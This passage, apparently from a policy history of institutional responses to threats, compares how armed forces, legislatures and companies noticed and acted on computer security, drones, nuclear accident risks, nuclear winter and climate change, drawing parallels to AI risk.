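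Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009, and it began work in May 2010. Lynn presents the breach as the turning point, while Warner says modest successes by two existing task forces helped convince Gates in 2008. Both could have mattered. Kaplan reports that the command's budget rose from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in three years. But it began with just over 500 posts, when planners expected it to need more than 900. In 2015 its second commander told Congress that its founders had sacrificed support functions to build fighting capability quickly.

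### Microsoft's memorandum and Google's disclosure

Microsoft did not exist in 1967, so it is fairer to time its response from May 1995, when Bill Gates told managers that the internet was the company's top priority. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red (a program that spreads between computers on its own) infected more than 350,000 machines in a day through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, and the consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both to consider replacing the web server software.

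On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all staff a memorandum, *Trustworthy Computing*, which told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 employees took training and searched for flaws, at a cost of about $100 million. Within a few weeks, the company had stated the problem, funded the work to fix it and accepted a delay. This contradicts the prediction that safety spending rises well before costly action, but supports the prediction that costly action follows a shock or pressure from customers. The results came slowly, and two further damaging worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread through Microsoft products in 2003.

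Google's case was different because the company was the victim. In *A new approach to China*, published on 12 January 2010, it disclosed that intruders from China had stolen intellectual property and tried to read the email of human rights activists. At least twenty other large companies had been targeted, and most of them kept quiet. Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and in March it moved the service to Hong Kong. It gave up part of a large market, although a local rival, Baidu, was already well ahead there. Google disclosed the attack only a month after detecting it, much faster than any government in this history, but it was reporting harm it had already suffered.

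| Step | US Defense Department | US Congress | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1967 | 1976 | No firm date; start the clock in 1995 |
| Stating | 1984 in a secret directive (17 years); 1995 in public (28 years) | 1976 on fraud; 1984 on power, banking and air traffic (8 years) | January 2002 (7 years) |
| Resourcing | About 1980 for a testing centre (13 years); 1998 for a joint task force (31 years) | 1987, when it gave a civilian agency the job (11 years) | Early 2002 (7 years) |
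| Acting at a cost | 2008, banning flash drives (41 years) | Sector by sector, including banks in 1999 (23 years) and the power grid in 2005 (29 years) | Early 2002, halting work on Windows (7 years) |

The gaps start at different dates and measure different things. Microsoft's gap looks short partly because it starts when specialists already knew the dangers of networks well.

### Owning the network and attacking other people's

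Defence was the first to notice the threat, by nine years, but this may reflect its position more than its alertness. It owned the ARPANET, and it broke into other countries' communications. Ware sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and knew how American spies were getting into Soviet and Chinese telephone and radio links. Around 1980 a few NSA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States. Warner's *Intelligence in Cyber—and Cyber in Intelligence* traces some cyber techniques to the intelligence profession.

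Experience of attacking explains well why a few people noticed the danger, but it explains the later steps much less well. Roberts, who was responsible for the ARPANET's design, found Ware's paper annoying. NSA managers were reluctant to repair flaws in products that their foreign targets also used, because the flaws made spying easier. The agency's attackers and defenders worked in buildings twenty minutes apart, and for years the attackers did not share what they knew with the defenders.

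Companies had shared computers in the 1960s too, and the 1970 task force included employees of Lockheed and IBM. Ware recalled that businesses began to worry only after fires, bombings and sprinkler floods, and then spent mostly on locks, guards and staff screening. Defence had secrets to lose and would bear the loss itself, which in the threshold model justifies concern at a lower probability. This is enough to explain why defence worried earlier than business, without assuming any special military foresight. The people who raised the early alarms were mostly civilian engineers, and the clearest military contribution was a wargame thirty years later. If people notice a danger early because they build and run the first systems, staff at frontier AI companies should notice the dangers of AI before military officers do.

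### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Attacks that use AI give some support to that expectation. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers were using its product. But government specialists had already forecast the general trend. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years.

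The increase became obvious in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The NCSC judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). Not all of these breaches involved AI.

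On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure since at least October. The British and American warnings came two or three months after the rise began, much faster than the Pentagon's response after 1967. But they came from an intelligence agency and a police force, so they are weak evidence about armed forces.

Some companies accepted a small loss of capability as a precaution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyber attacks from its new model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, giving up most of its control over how people use the remaining capability, since anyone with enough computing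 power can now run the model without the company's supervision.

Legislators had moved less. The main AI safety bill in the US Congress was still pending in mid-October. The 1986 act already lets prosecutors charge an intruder who uses an AI agent, so Congress has no urgent need to create a new offence. It is harder for Congress to decide whether to hold a company responsible for what attackers do with its model, or an operator responsible for leaving known flaws unrepaired, because the businesses that would bear the costs can lobby against such rules.

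## Drones: adopting them and defending against them

Critics have accused the US armed forces of buying drones too slowly and of noticing too late what other people's drones could do. Israel used drones in combat decades before most countries, but it was also too late in recognising what other people's drones could do. In October 2023, Hamas used small drones carrying explosives to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border.

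### The Air Force and the Predator

In April 2008 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". He also recalled that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the Air Force would not help pay for "a vehicle without a pilot" (Gates, 2008, *Gates’ “Maxwell Speech”*). By 2008 the Pentagon had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001.

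Spinetta (2013), in *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, applied Rosen's theory of promotion to the problem. Over five years, the promotion rate to major fell from 96 to 78 percent for drone officers, while the rate in other fields stayed between 91 and 96 percent. Pilots had to command a wing, a large unit usually made up of several squadrons, before they could become generals. Drone pilots had only one wing to command, while fighter pilots had 26. Under the rules for the 2012 selection board, candidates also needed 50 recent hours in a particular type of crewed aircraft, so officers who had flown only drones could not compete.

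The promotion rate was probably low in part because the Air Force had staffed drone units with some pilots who had failed medical tests and others who did not want to be there. General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, admitted that its policies had created a "leper colony". Schwartz set up a separate career field for drone pilots in 2010, Gates ordered better routes to senior rank in 2011, and Congress demanded a report. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019), by the congressional auditors at the GAO, found that drone pilots' promotion rates had matched those of other pilots since 2013, although fewer career-building staff posts required their expertise.

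Israel had started building drones much earlier. Abraham Karem, the engineer whose designs led to the Predator, built his first drone for the Israeli Air Force during the 1973 war, according to HistoryNet. In 1982 Israeli drones helped find the Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon that Israeli jets then destroyed. Around that time an Israeli officer showed James Woolsey, a future director of the CIA, a dirt airstrip in Galilee from which drones filmed southern Lebanon.

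When Woolsey took over the CIA in February 1993, President Clinton was complaining that nobody could find the Serb guns shelling Sarajevo, according to the National Security Archive. Strickland, Woolsey's staff officer for the project, recounts in *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone* that the Pentagon's drone office offered a system that would take more than a year and cost at least $100 million. Afterwards, a CIA engineer and pilot, whom Strickland calls only Jane, told Woolsey that her team could do it much faster with one of Karem's designs. The drone was flying over Bosnia after roughly six months of work. Jane's fiercest opponent had been her own manager, so fighter pilots were not the only people who resisted drones.

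Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, disputes the claim that pilots resisted drones. He looked for cases of pilots obstructing them and found none "of any consequence". Air Force drones flew more than 3,400 combat missions in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Air Force made nearly all of the Pentagon's research requests for such aircraft in the early 1970s. Ehrhard argues that drones then lost to better alternatives, including spy satellites, the U-2 and cruise missiles. Drones were hard to recover and, before satellite navigation, had no cheap way to determine their position. Secret intelligence budgets had paid for much of the work, so few ordinary Air Force officers had any stake in it. The study's preface suggests a reason for the refusal in 1992: the Air Force was then winding down a huge stealth drone programme that Congress had cut.

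Ehrhard also describes a test of civilian intervention. In November 1993 the Pentagon's civilian leaders took control of drone development away from the services and gave it to a new central office. Ehrhard compares their reasoning to Posen's. The arrangement collapsed within five years.

Ehrhard was a retired colonel working for the Air Force's chief of staff, and an institute founded by the Air Force Association published his study. The same institute published a paper in which Richard Whittle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits the Air Force alone, and chiefly General John Jumper, with arming the Predator. The armed version made its first strike in Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, four years after the Air Force had taken over the programme. Ehrhard and Whittle plainly sympathise with the Air Force, but critics who say it obstructed drones would still have to produce evidence,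 and Ehrhard could not find any.

The disagreement is partly about dates. Ehrhard's study stops in 2000, and immature technology is a good explanation for most of the delay until about 1990, but a poor one for the years after 2001, when drones worked and commanders wanted more than they could get. Careers and culture fit that period better. Lee, a political scientist at RAND, concludes that competing cultural norms explain an "uneven and halting" approach to the Predator, and notes that Congress routinely added money for more of them. General Michael Moseley, whom Gates removed as chief of staff, replied that Gates suffered from "this-war-itis", as Air Force Magazine reports, and that the Air Force had to prepare for future wars as well. The Air Force eventually expanded its round-the-clock drone patrols from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015, but then ran short of pilots. In fiscal 2019 it had 1,320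 drone pilots for 1,652 authorised posts, according to auditors' figures reported by Air Force Times (2020).

### Quadcopters over Mosul

In his 2008 speech Gates also praised the Air Force because nobody had attacked American ground troops from the air for more than half a century. The US Army therefore had a sensible reason to spend its money elsewhere, and after the Cold War it cut most of its short-range air defence units.

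Even so, specialists had noticed the danger from drones. From 2002 the Pentagon ran Black Dart, a regular exercise in which the services practised detecting and bringing down drones. The exercise was small and did not lead to equipment for ordinary units.

In early October 2016 Kurdish fighters near Mosul, in northern Iraq, brought down a small Islamic State drone and took it away to examine. It exploded, killing two of them and wounding two French soldiers. Within months the group was dropping small bombs on Iraqi troops from shop-bought quadcopters. General Raymond Thomas, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May 2017 that 70 drones had appeared in one 24-hour period, with 12 overhead at once, and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped. American fighter jets controlled the sky above Mosul, but they were of little use against drones the size of a dinner tray flying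 just above the rooftops.

The Pentagon had asked Congress in July 2016 for $20 million to counter such drones, 14 years after the first Black Dart. It opened a joint office for the problem in 2020, 18 years after that exercise. A fairer starting point is January 2013, when DJI, the Chinese company that came to dominate the market, launched its first popular model. In 2002 there was no cheap, stable quadcopter that anyone could fly. Counting from 2013, the Pentagon took three years to make its first request for money for use in the field and seven to open the joint office. Even 18 years is much shorter than the 31 years the department took to set up a joint unit to defend its computer networks.

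The early defences were also very expensive. General David Perkins told an army conference in March 2017 that an American ally had used a Patriot missile to shoot down a quadcopter that cost about $200. The table compares the cost of that interception with the cost of later options. Prices are rounded public estimates. The ratios for the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone are based on $35,000, the midpoint of the $20,000 to $50,000 range.

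| Drone | Interceptor | Cost of interceptor divided by cost of drone |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, $200 | Patriot missile, about $3 million | 15,000 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Newer Patriot missile, about $4 million | 114 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Coyote, a small American interceptor, about $100,000 | 3 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Ukrainian interceptor drone, about $2,500 | 0.07 |

A $4 million Patriot missile is still worth firing at a drone that would otherwise hit a crowded barracks, but an attacker can build drones faster than the defender can build Patriots. Ukraine, which faced hundreds of drones on some nights, developed the cheapest defence.

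### What manufacturers and Congress did

DJI acted before the Pentagon had a joint counter-drone office. In 2013 it began adding software that stopped its drones from flying near airports. In January 2015 a government employee crashed a DJI quadcopter in the White House grounds, and within days the company released an update that blocked flights over central Washington. In early 2017 it blocked flights over much of northern Iraq and parts of Syria. Each restriction could cost DJI a few sales, but none threatened the business.

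The software worked much better against careless owners than against enemies. Users could skip the update or alter the program, and anyone could build a drone from parts that had no such software. In January 2025 DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot could dismiss, arguing that enforcement was the regulators' job. DJI had been quick to recognise a hazard in its own product, but because its remedy was voluntary, the company could withdraw it at any time.

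Congress at first made drones harder to regulate. In February 2012 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, from writing new rules for hobby aircraft, and it did not repeal that ban until 2018. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the security risks of drones in July 2012, so some members had noticed the danger six years before the repeal.

The counter-drone laws of 2016 and 2018 exempted some federal agencies from existing restrictions. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime. Jamming or intercepting its control signal can also be a crime. In December 2016 Congress exempted the Defense Department when protecting certain nuclear, missile defence and space sites, and a year later widened the list. In October 2018 it gave similar powers to the departments of Homeland Security and Justice. State and local police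 did not get such powers until December 2025.

The first of these laws came less than three months after the deaths near Mosul, which is fast for a legislature. But it covered a short list of sites, and Congress spent the next nine years extending it.

### Warnings from other people's wars

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, using Turkish drones that fired missiles and Israeli ones that crashed into their targets. Analysts working from photographs and video soon counted 185 Armenian tanks and 182 artillery pieces lost, though drones did not account for all of them. Azerbaijan had used one of the Israeli models against Armenian forces in April 2016, so the Armenians had more than four years' notice, but their Soviet-designed air defences could do little against small, slow targets.

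The next cases are harder to dismiss than this one, which officers elsewhere could explain away by pointing to the army's poverty and old equipment.

On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. It killed three soldiers, the first American ground troops to die in an attack by enemy aircraft since the Korean War, and injured more than 40 other people. Early accounts suggested that the defenders had mistaken the drone for one of their own returning to base. Officials later thought it had probably flown too low for anyone to detect.

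Russia had recognised the threat of drones flown from Ukraine, but it still parked bombers in the open, where they were exposed to drones launched nearby. It had as much experience of drone warfare as any country except Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones had first struck its bomber bases in December 2022. Satellite photographs from 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings of parked bombers, apparently as cheap protection. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. At a high estimate of $2,000 each, the drones would have cost $234,000 in total. Russia no longer builds the main types of bomber that it lost.

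On 27 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to coordinate American counter-drone work. That was 19 months after the attack on Tower 22 and less than three months after the Ukrainian strike. According to the War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months*, the task force made more than $30 million of rapid purchases in its first six months. That is about the price of seven new Patriot missiles.

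On 1 March 2026, soon after war began between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone got past the air defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The strike came twenty-five months after the attack on Tower 22. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it killed six American soldiers in an operations centre more than ten miles from the main army base. The Pentagon maintained that the site had been well prepared, but survivors disagreed. One survivor, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US troops detail chaos of deadliest strike on American forces* (2026), put its fortification "in the none category".

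### How much the law explains

Over 17 nights in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to some of the country's most advanced fighters, and nobody shot one down. Officers have often blamed the law for such cases. Under the 2016 act as later amended, a site in the United States has special powers to counter drones only if its work falls within one of nine missions, which include nuclear deterrence and national air defence but not ordinary training.

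Inspectors from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General visited ten American sites where drones had intruded, and their *Management Advisory* (2026) puts much of the blame on the department. The inspectors found more than 20 internal policy documents, some of which contradicted one another. The Pentagon's policy office and the services kept different lists of qualifying sites. A 2020 policy required bases to buy and test counter-drone equipment before applying for permission to use it, so a commander could spend a good deal of money and then be refused. Military Times (2026) noted that war games by the army and RAND had revealed similar confusion.

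Every American base, listed or not, also kept the right to defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent. The law therefore made it hard to jam a drone that was only watching, but commanders could still stop one that was attacking. The act applies only in the United States and its territories, so it cannot explain what happened in Jordan or Kuwait.

The department removed some of the difficulty by changing its own policy, which is the best evidence that it had created much of the difficulty itself. On 8 December 2025 Hegseth signed a policy that widened the area base commanders could defend, named unauthorised drone surveillance as a threat and let service leaders decide which sites qualified (DefenseScoop, 2026). In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 he told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone requests as an operational risk. He blamed "self-imposed restrictions"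 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

Some of the restrictions have a good purpose. Jamming a drone can disrupt the navigation and radar of passing airliners, so a false alarm near an airport could be far more dangerous than the drone. Vincent (2026) reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that, under an agreement between five departments in November 2026, the FAA will review new counter-drone systems quickly and can close airspace if it thinks they are unsafe. A law that kept this check but covered every base would probably have served the armed forces better than the list of nine missions.

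The armed forces expected the worst threats to come from aircraft, missiles and bombs like their own. They had practised against drones since 2002, so they had not missed the threat altogether, but they gave it little money or attention until a militia with shop-bought equipment had held up an army. Even after Mosul, Karabakh and Tower 22, some exposed posts still had no working defence. Owning thousands of drones seems to have helped very little. The Air Force thought of a drone as an aircraft with a remote pilot, and nobody specialised in quadcopters carrying grenades. An army officer would have expected the Air Force to deal with anything that flew, and a fighter pilot would hardly have considered a quadcopter a target.

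Much of the work was still basic in late 2026. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force, said after its first year that it had "a ton of work to do" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force*). In November, more than 14 months after its creation, it was turning to the intelligence agencies for assessments of the threat (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*). A contractor cites the head of US Northern Command as saying that drones intrude on military installations once or twice a day (Vincent, 2026, *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*). He could not tell whether the number was growing or the sensors were getting better. The contractor sells drone-tracking software and so has an interest in the problem, but she described current practice in detail.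 On deployments as recent as 2025, she said, officers and sergeants typed each sighting into a spreadsheet, then rebuilt it as a slide for their commander.

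## Dangers in an institution's own technology: nuclear weapons and fossil fuels

People in the US Army could worry about quadcopters over Mosul without criticising the army's own equipment. Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels are closer comparisons for loss of control over AI because their owners depended on them, and those owners left good records of what they knew.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

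In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to study how the US armed forces managed the risk of accidents with their own nuclear weapons, and to test two theories. High-reliability theory comes from research on unusually safe organisations such as aircraft carriers. Its recommendations, according to *High reliability organizations* (2019), include backup channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training and learning from near misses. Perrow's normal-accident theory implies that a serious accident will eventually happen, however well people manage the system.

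High-reliability theorists expect a backup to catch the failure of the main system, while Perrow's followers expect it to make the whole system harder to understand and to encourage people to take more risks. The two groups also disagree about learning from mistakes. If people are blamed for the mistakes they report, they will report fewer, and their superiors may take each near miss as proof that the system works.

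During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer in a car stopped them on the runway.

In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, in Greenland. Its crew had been monitoring the early-warning radar station there so that headquarters could tell a Soviet attack from a communications failure. If the aircraft had hit the station and a bomb had caused a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have received much the same signals as in a real attack. The patrol, meant as a safeguard, had created a new way for a war to start by mistake. Soon after this shock, the Air Force took the costly step of ending routine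 alert flights with nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons were a hard test for normal-accident theory, because none had ever exploded by accident with nuclear force, but Sagan concluded that the theory explained the archival evidence better than high-reliability theory did. A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that the safeguards worked. The absence of such an accident can't settle the matter, because even if the chance of a disaster had been 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through the 48 years from 1945 to 1993 without one would have been 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62 percent. The National Security Archive quotes a view from one of the weapons laboratories that such risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

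### Who put locks on nuclear weapons

A weapon can also go off because someone without authority uses it. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (October 1958), Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. Iklé worked at RAND, which the Air Force funded, so the idea began close to the armed forces. The Air Force had also begun its own studies of nuclear weapon safety by then, but the push to fit locks came from Congress.

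In 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses of Congress, asked the weapons scientists Harold Agnew and John Foster to look into electronic locks. That November and December some of its members inspected NATO bases in Europe, where allied forces had aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads. The law required the United States to keep custody of these warheads. In a secret session, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, called what they had found "just a token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. At one base, officers relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

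The committee recommended electronic devices in its report to the president, and the government's nuclear laboratories developed them. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), covered weapons held for both American and allied forces. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks.

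The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had been sceptical. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* describes a paper from the custody dispute in which they found the existing arrangements satisfactory. By September 1962 their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, accepted locks for some places but told Holifield's committee, "We can be disarmed, in effect", by a device introduced in a hurry. If an enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would have weapons they could not fire. The objection was serious because a nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders it and never at any other time, and a lock that helps prevent unauthorised use can also block authorised use.

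Holifield agreed with Lemnitzer more than one might expect. He told the general that Kennedy's officials had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated", and that locks on weapons aboard American ships could cause needless delay. The committee had quickly recognised the risk of an ally misusing an American bomb, but was much less worried about misuse by Americans. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for its Minuteman missiles until it had a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

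The committee's inspection counts against the theory that legislators wait for a "fire alarm". Its members and their own scientific advisers went looking for hazards, and found one that the public could not have complained about because it was secret. But the Joint Committee, which Congress abolished in 1977, had unusual legal powers over nuclear matters, so its inspection is weak evidence of how an ordinary committee would behave.

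### The Pentagon's answer on nuclear winter

For decades scientists studied the blast, fallout and ozone damage that a nuclear war would cause, but gave almost no thought to smoke. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that smoke from burning forests and cities could darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks. In December 1983 five researchers, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a fuller study in *Science* and called the result "nuclear winter". According to GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), the five calculated that explosions totalling about 100 megatons, less than 1 percent of the American and Soviet arsenals, could cool the Earth's surface by 36 to 72 degrees Fahrenheit (20 to 40 degrees Celsius). The smoke might reach the attacker's country even if the enemy never fired back.

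The Pentagon began funding research on nuclear winter early, with $400,000 in fiscal 1983 and $1.1 million the next year. It also paid for a review by the National Academy of Sciences, which judged the theory plausible but very uncertain. The National Security Archive reports that a 1983 study at Lawrence Livermore, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, found that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature".

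In 1984 Congress passed a law requiring the defense secretary to review the science on how nuclear war could affect the climate by 1 March 1985, assess what it implied for targeting, arms control and civil defence, and explain how the government would use the results. The secretary, Caspar Weinberger, replied in a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985). He accepted that severe cooling was possible, but argued that nobody could yet predict its size or duration, even roughly.

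Some of his criticisms of the *Science* study were fair. Its model of the atmosphere had only one dimension, height, so it could not show how oceans would keep coasts warmer. A study for the Pentagon had found that fires outside cities would produce 30 to 300 times less smoke than the model assumed, depending on the season. But the Pentagon's own early results from three-dimensional models were mixed. Rain might wash out a lot of the smoke, while sunlight might heat the rest and keep it in the air longer.

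Weinberger concluded that the government's existing policies remained sound and that it should keep deterring the Soviet Union, modernising its own weapons, negotiating arms reductions and pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for shooting down missiles. He suggested that even a single layer of missile defence might limit the climatic effects more than any arms cut the Soviet Union was likely to accept. He applied an uneven standard of proof, because he thought the climate science too uncertain to justify new policies but offered as a remedy a defence that was still a research programme. In the last two pages, he accused Soviet scientists of borrowing American models and exaggerating the results for propaganda.

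Carl Sagan told two House subcommittees that month that the report would earn a D, or perhaps a C minus, as a student paper. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called Sagan's testimony "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement" (Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*). Congress was also dissatisfied with the report and ordered a second one for March 1986.

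Meanwhile, a consulting firm had reported to the Pentagon that moving people out of cities would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival. The Pentagon did not publish the report, though it released a copy to a newspaper under freedom of information law (Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*). When GAO asked in 1986 what had changed, an official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff said that they had issued no new guidance and planned none. Target planners still counted only the damage from the immediate blast when assessing the consequences of an attack.

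The Pentagon had paid for research before its secretary issued a formal statement, which he did because the law required it. Its caution about rewriting war plans on the basis of a three-year-old theory is defensible, but leaving smoke out of the planners' calculations altogether is harder to justify, since the National Academy had advised including such effects in studies of nuclear war.

### What Exxon predicted and what it said

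Scientists at oil companies recorded forecasts of global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) covers 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by people at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 usable forecasts, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

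The simpler of the study's two tests compares forecast warming per decade with what thermometers later recorded. A forecast passes if the difference between the two is small enough to be statistical noise, at the 95 percent level. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63 percent. But a scientist can understand the climate well and still guess wrongly how much fuel people will burn. The other test allows for this by calculating the warming that each forecast implies for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

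implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

Forcing is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, and a doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7. If carbon dioxide rises from 340 to 410 parts per million, forcing rises by 5.35 × ln(410/340), or about 1.0. If the temperature rises by 0.5 degrees Celsius over the same period, the implied warming from a doubling is 0.5 × 3.7 / 1.0, or 1.85 degrees. Twelve of the 16 forecasts passed this test. The study's highest figure, 83 percent, comes from using the simpler test and counting each graph or table once, so that 10 out of 12 pass.

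Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, on which a perfect forecast scores 100 percent and one no more accurate than assuming no warming scores zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67 percent on both tests, and forecasts from its own models averaged 72 and 75 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on the simpler test. Exxon's scientists correctly expected that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

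In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of warming in 2013, 36 years after the first internal forecast in the study. Exxon's staff had noticed the hazard and the company had funded good research on it, but its leaders publicly cast doubt on the findings.

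Two of the study's three authors have advised on lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, and the surviving documents may not be typical of everything Exxon's managers read. But the scoring is arithmetic that anyone can repeat. A better defence of the managers is that in 1982 they could not know which forecasts would prove right. The earliest, from 1977, predicted far too much warming. This uncertainty could justify delaying expensive changes, but not making statements that contradicted the company's own evidence. The company's scientists published some of their work, so the executives could not claim that they had no access to it.

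### Armed forces and the climate

The US Navy paid for some of the earliest research on global warming. In *The US Navy and Climate Change*, Crawford describes how Roger Revelle, a Navy-funded oceanographer and former naval officer, told a House committee in 1956 that warming might open the Arctic Ocean to shipping, which would make the Soviet Union "a great maritime nation". Congress had therefore heard about the danger, described partly as a gain for a rival, 21 years before Exxon's first known forecast.

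In May 1990 Terry Kelley, at the Naval War College, wrote an 86-page paper on what global warming would mean for the Navy. Rising seas would threaten its bases, and changes in the ocean's temperature and salt content would affect the sonar it used to find submarines. Kelley wanted the Navy to lead the Pentagon's research. The next military papers in the Center for Climate and Security's *Chronology of Military and Intelligence Concerns About Climate Change* (2017) date from 2003, though The Black Vault, a document archive, lists a military thesis on global warming from 1999.

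Climate change became a respectable subject in the American military in 2007, when about a dozen retired admirals and generals called it a "threat multiplier" in a report for CNA, a research organisation with close ties to the Navy. They argued that drought, floods and migration would weaken fragile governments and draw American forces into more crises. The Pentagon included climate change in its defence strategy in 2008, and a Navy task force began planning for the Arctic, according to the National Academies. Erickson, a military historian, says the military's acceptance of the issue might surprise Americans who think of it as partisan.

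The armed forces accepted that climate change was a threat but were not ready for it. In 2019 an Army War College report, quoted by the Center for Climate and Security, called the Defense Department "precariously underprepared". In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly dismissed climate work as not the department's business. Institutions can lose sight of a threat they once recognised, as also happened when Reagan's directive on computer security was forgotten.

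Before the 1997 negotiations in Kyoto on limiting greenhouse gases, the Pentagon agreed that climate change posed "serious dangers to our nation and the world", according to a document published by the National Security Archive, but it wanted the treaty to protect military operations and training. It calculated that a 10 percent cut in fuel would reduce the Air Force's flying by 210,000 hours a year and leave crews unready for combat. Military operations and training produced about 0.8 percent of American carbon emissions, so an exemption would have done little harm to the climate. The Pentagon also accepted that an American emissions trading scheme should cover its buildings and ordinary vehicles.

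Crawford writes that American negotiators won an exemption for most military emissions. But *National security and climate change* (2022) quotes Burkely Hermann, who found in the negotiating papers that the exemptions were narrower than the Pentagon had wanted. They covered international operations authorised by the United Nations or consistent with its charter.

Congress took decades to act on Revelle's testimony. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Inter Press Service reports that some conservative lawmakers also took up the Pentagon's concern, arguing that the Kyoto treaty would "hamstring American military operations". Congress passed its first very large climate law in 2022, 66 years after Revelle testified. The law mostly subsidised clean energy rather than limiting emissions,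 and Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025.

### The historical cases compared

The last column shows the number of years from the first clear warning to the first significant spending in response. It does not show the time until costly action, which in several cases never happened.

| Case | Type of threat | Who noticed | Who stated it | Who paid | Years from noticing to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
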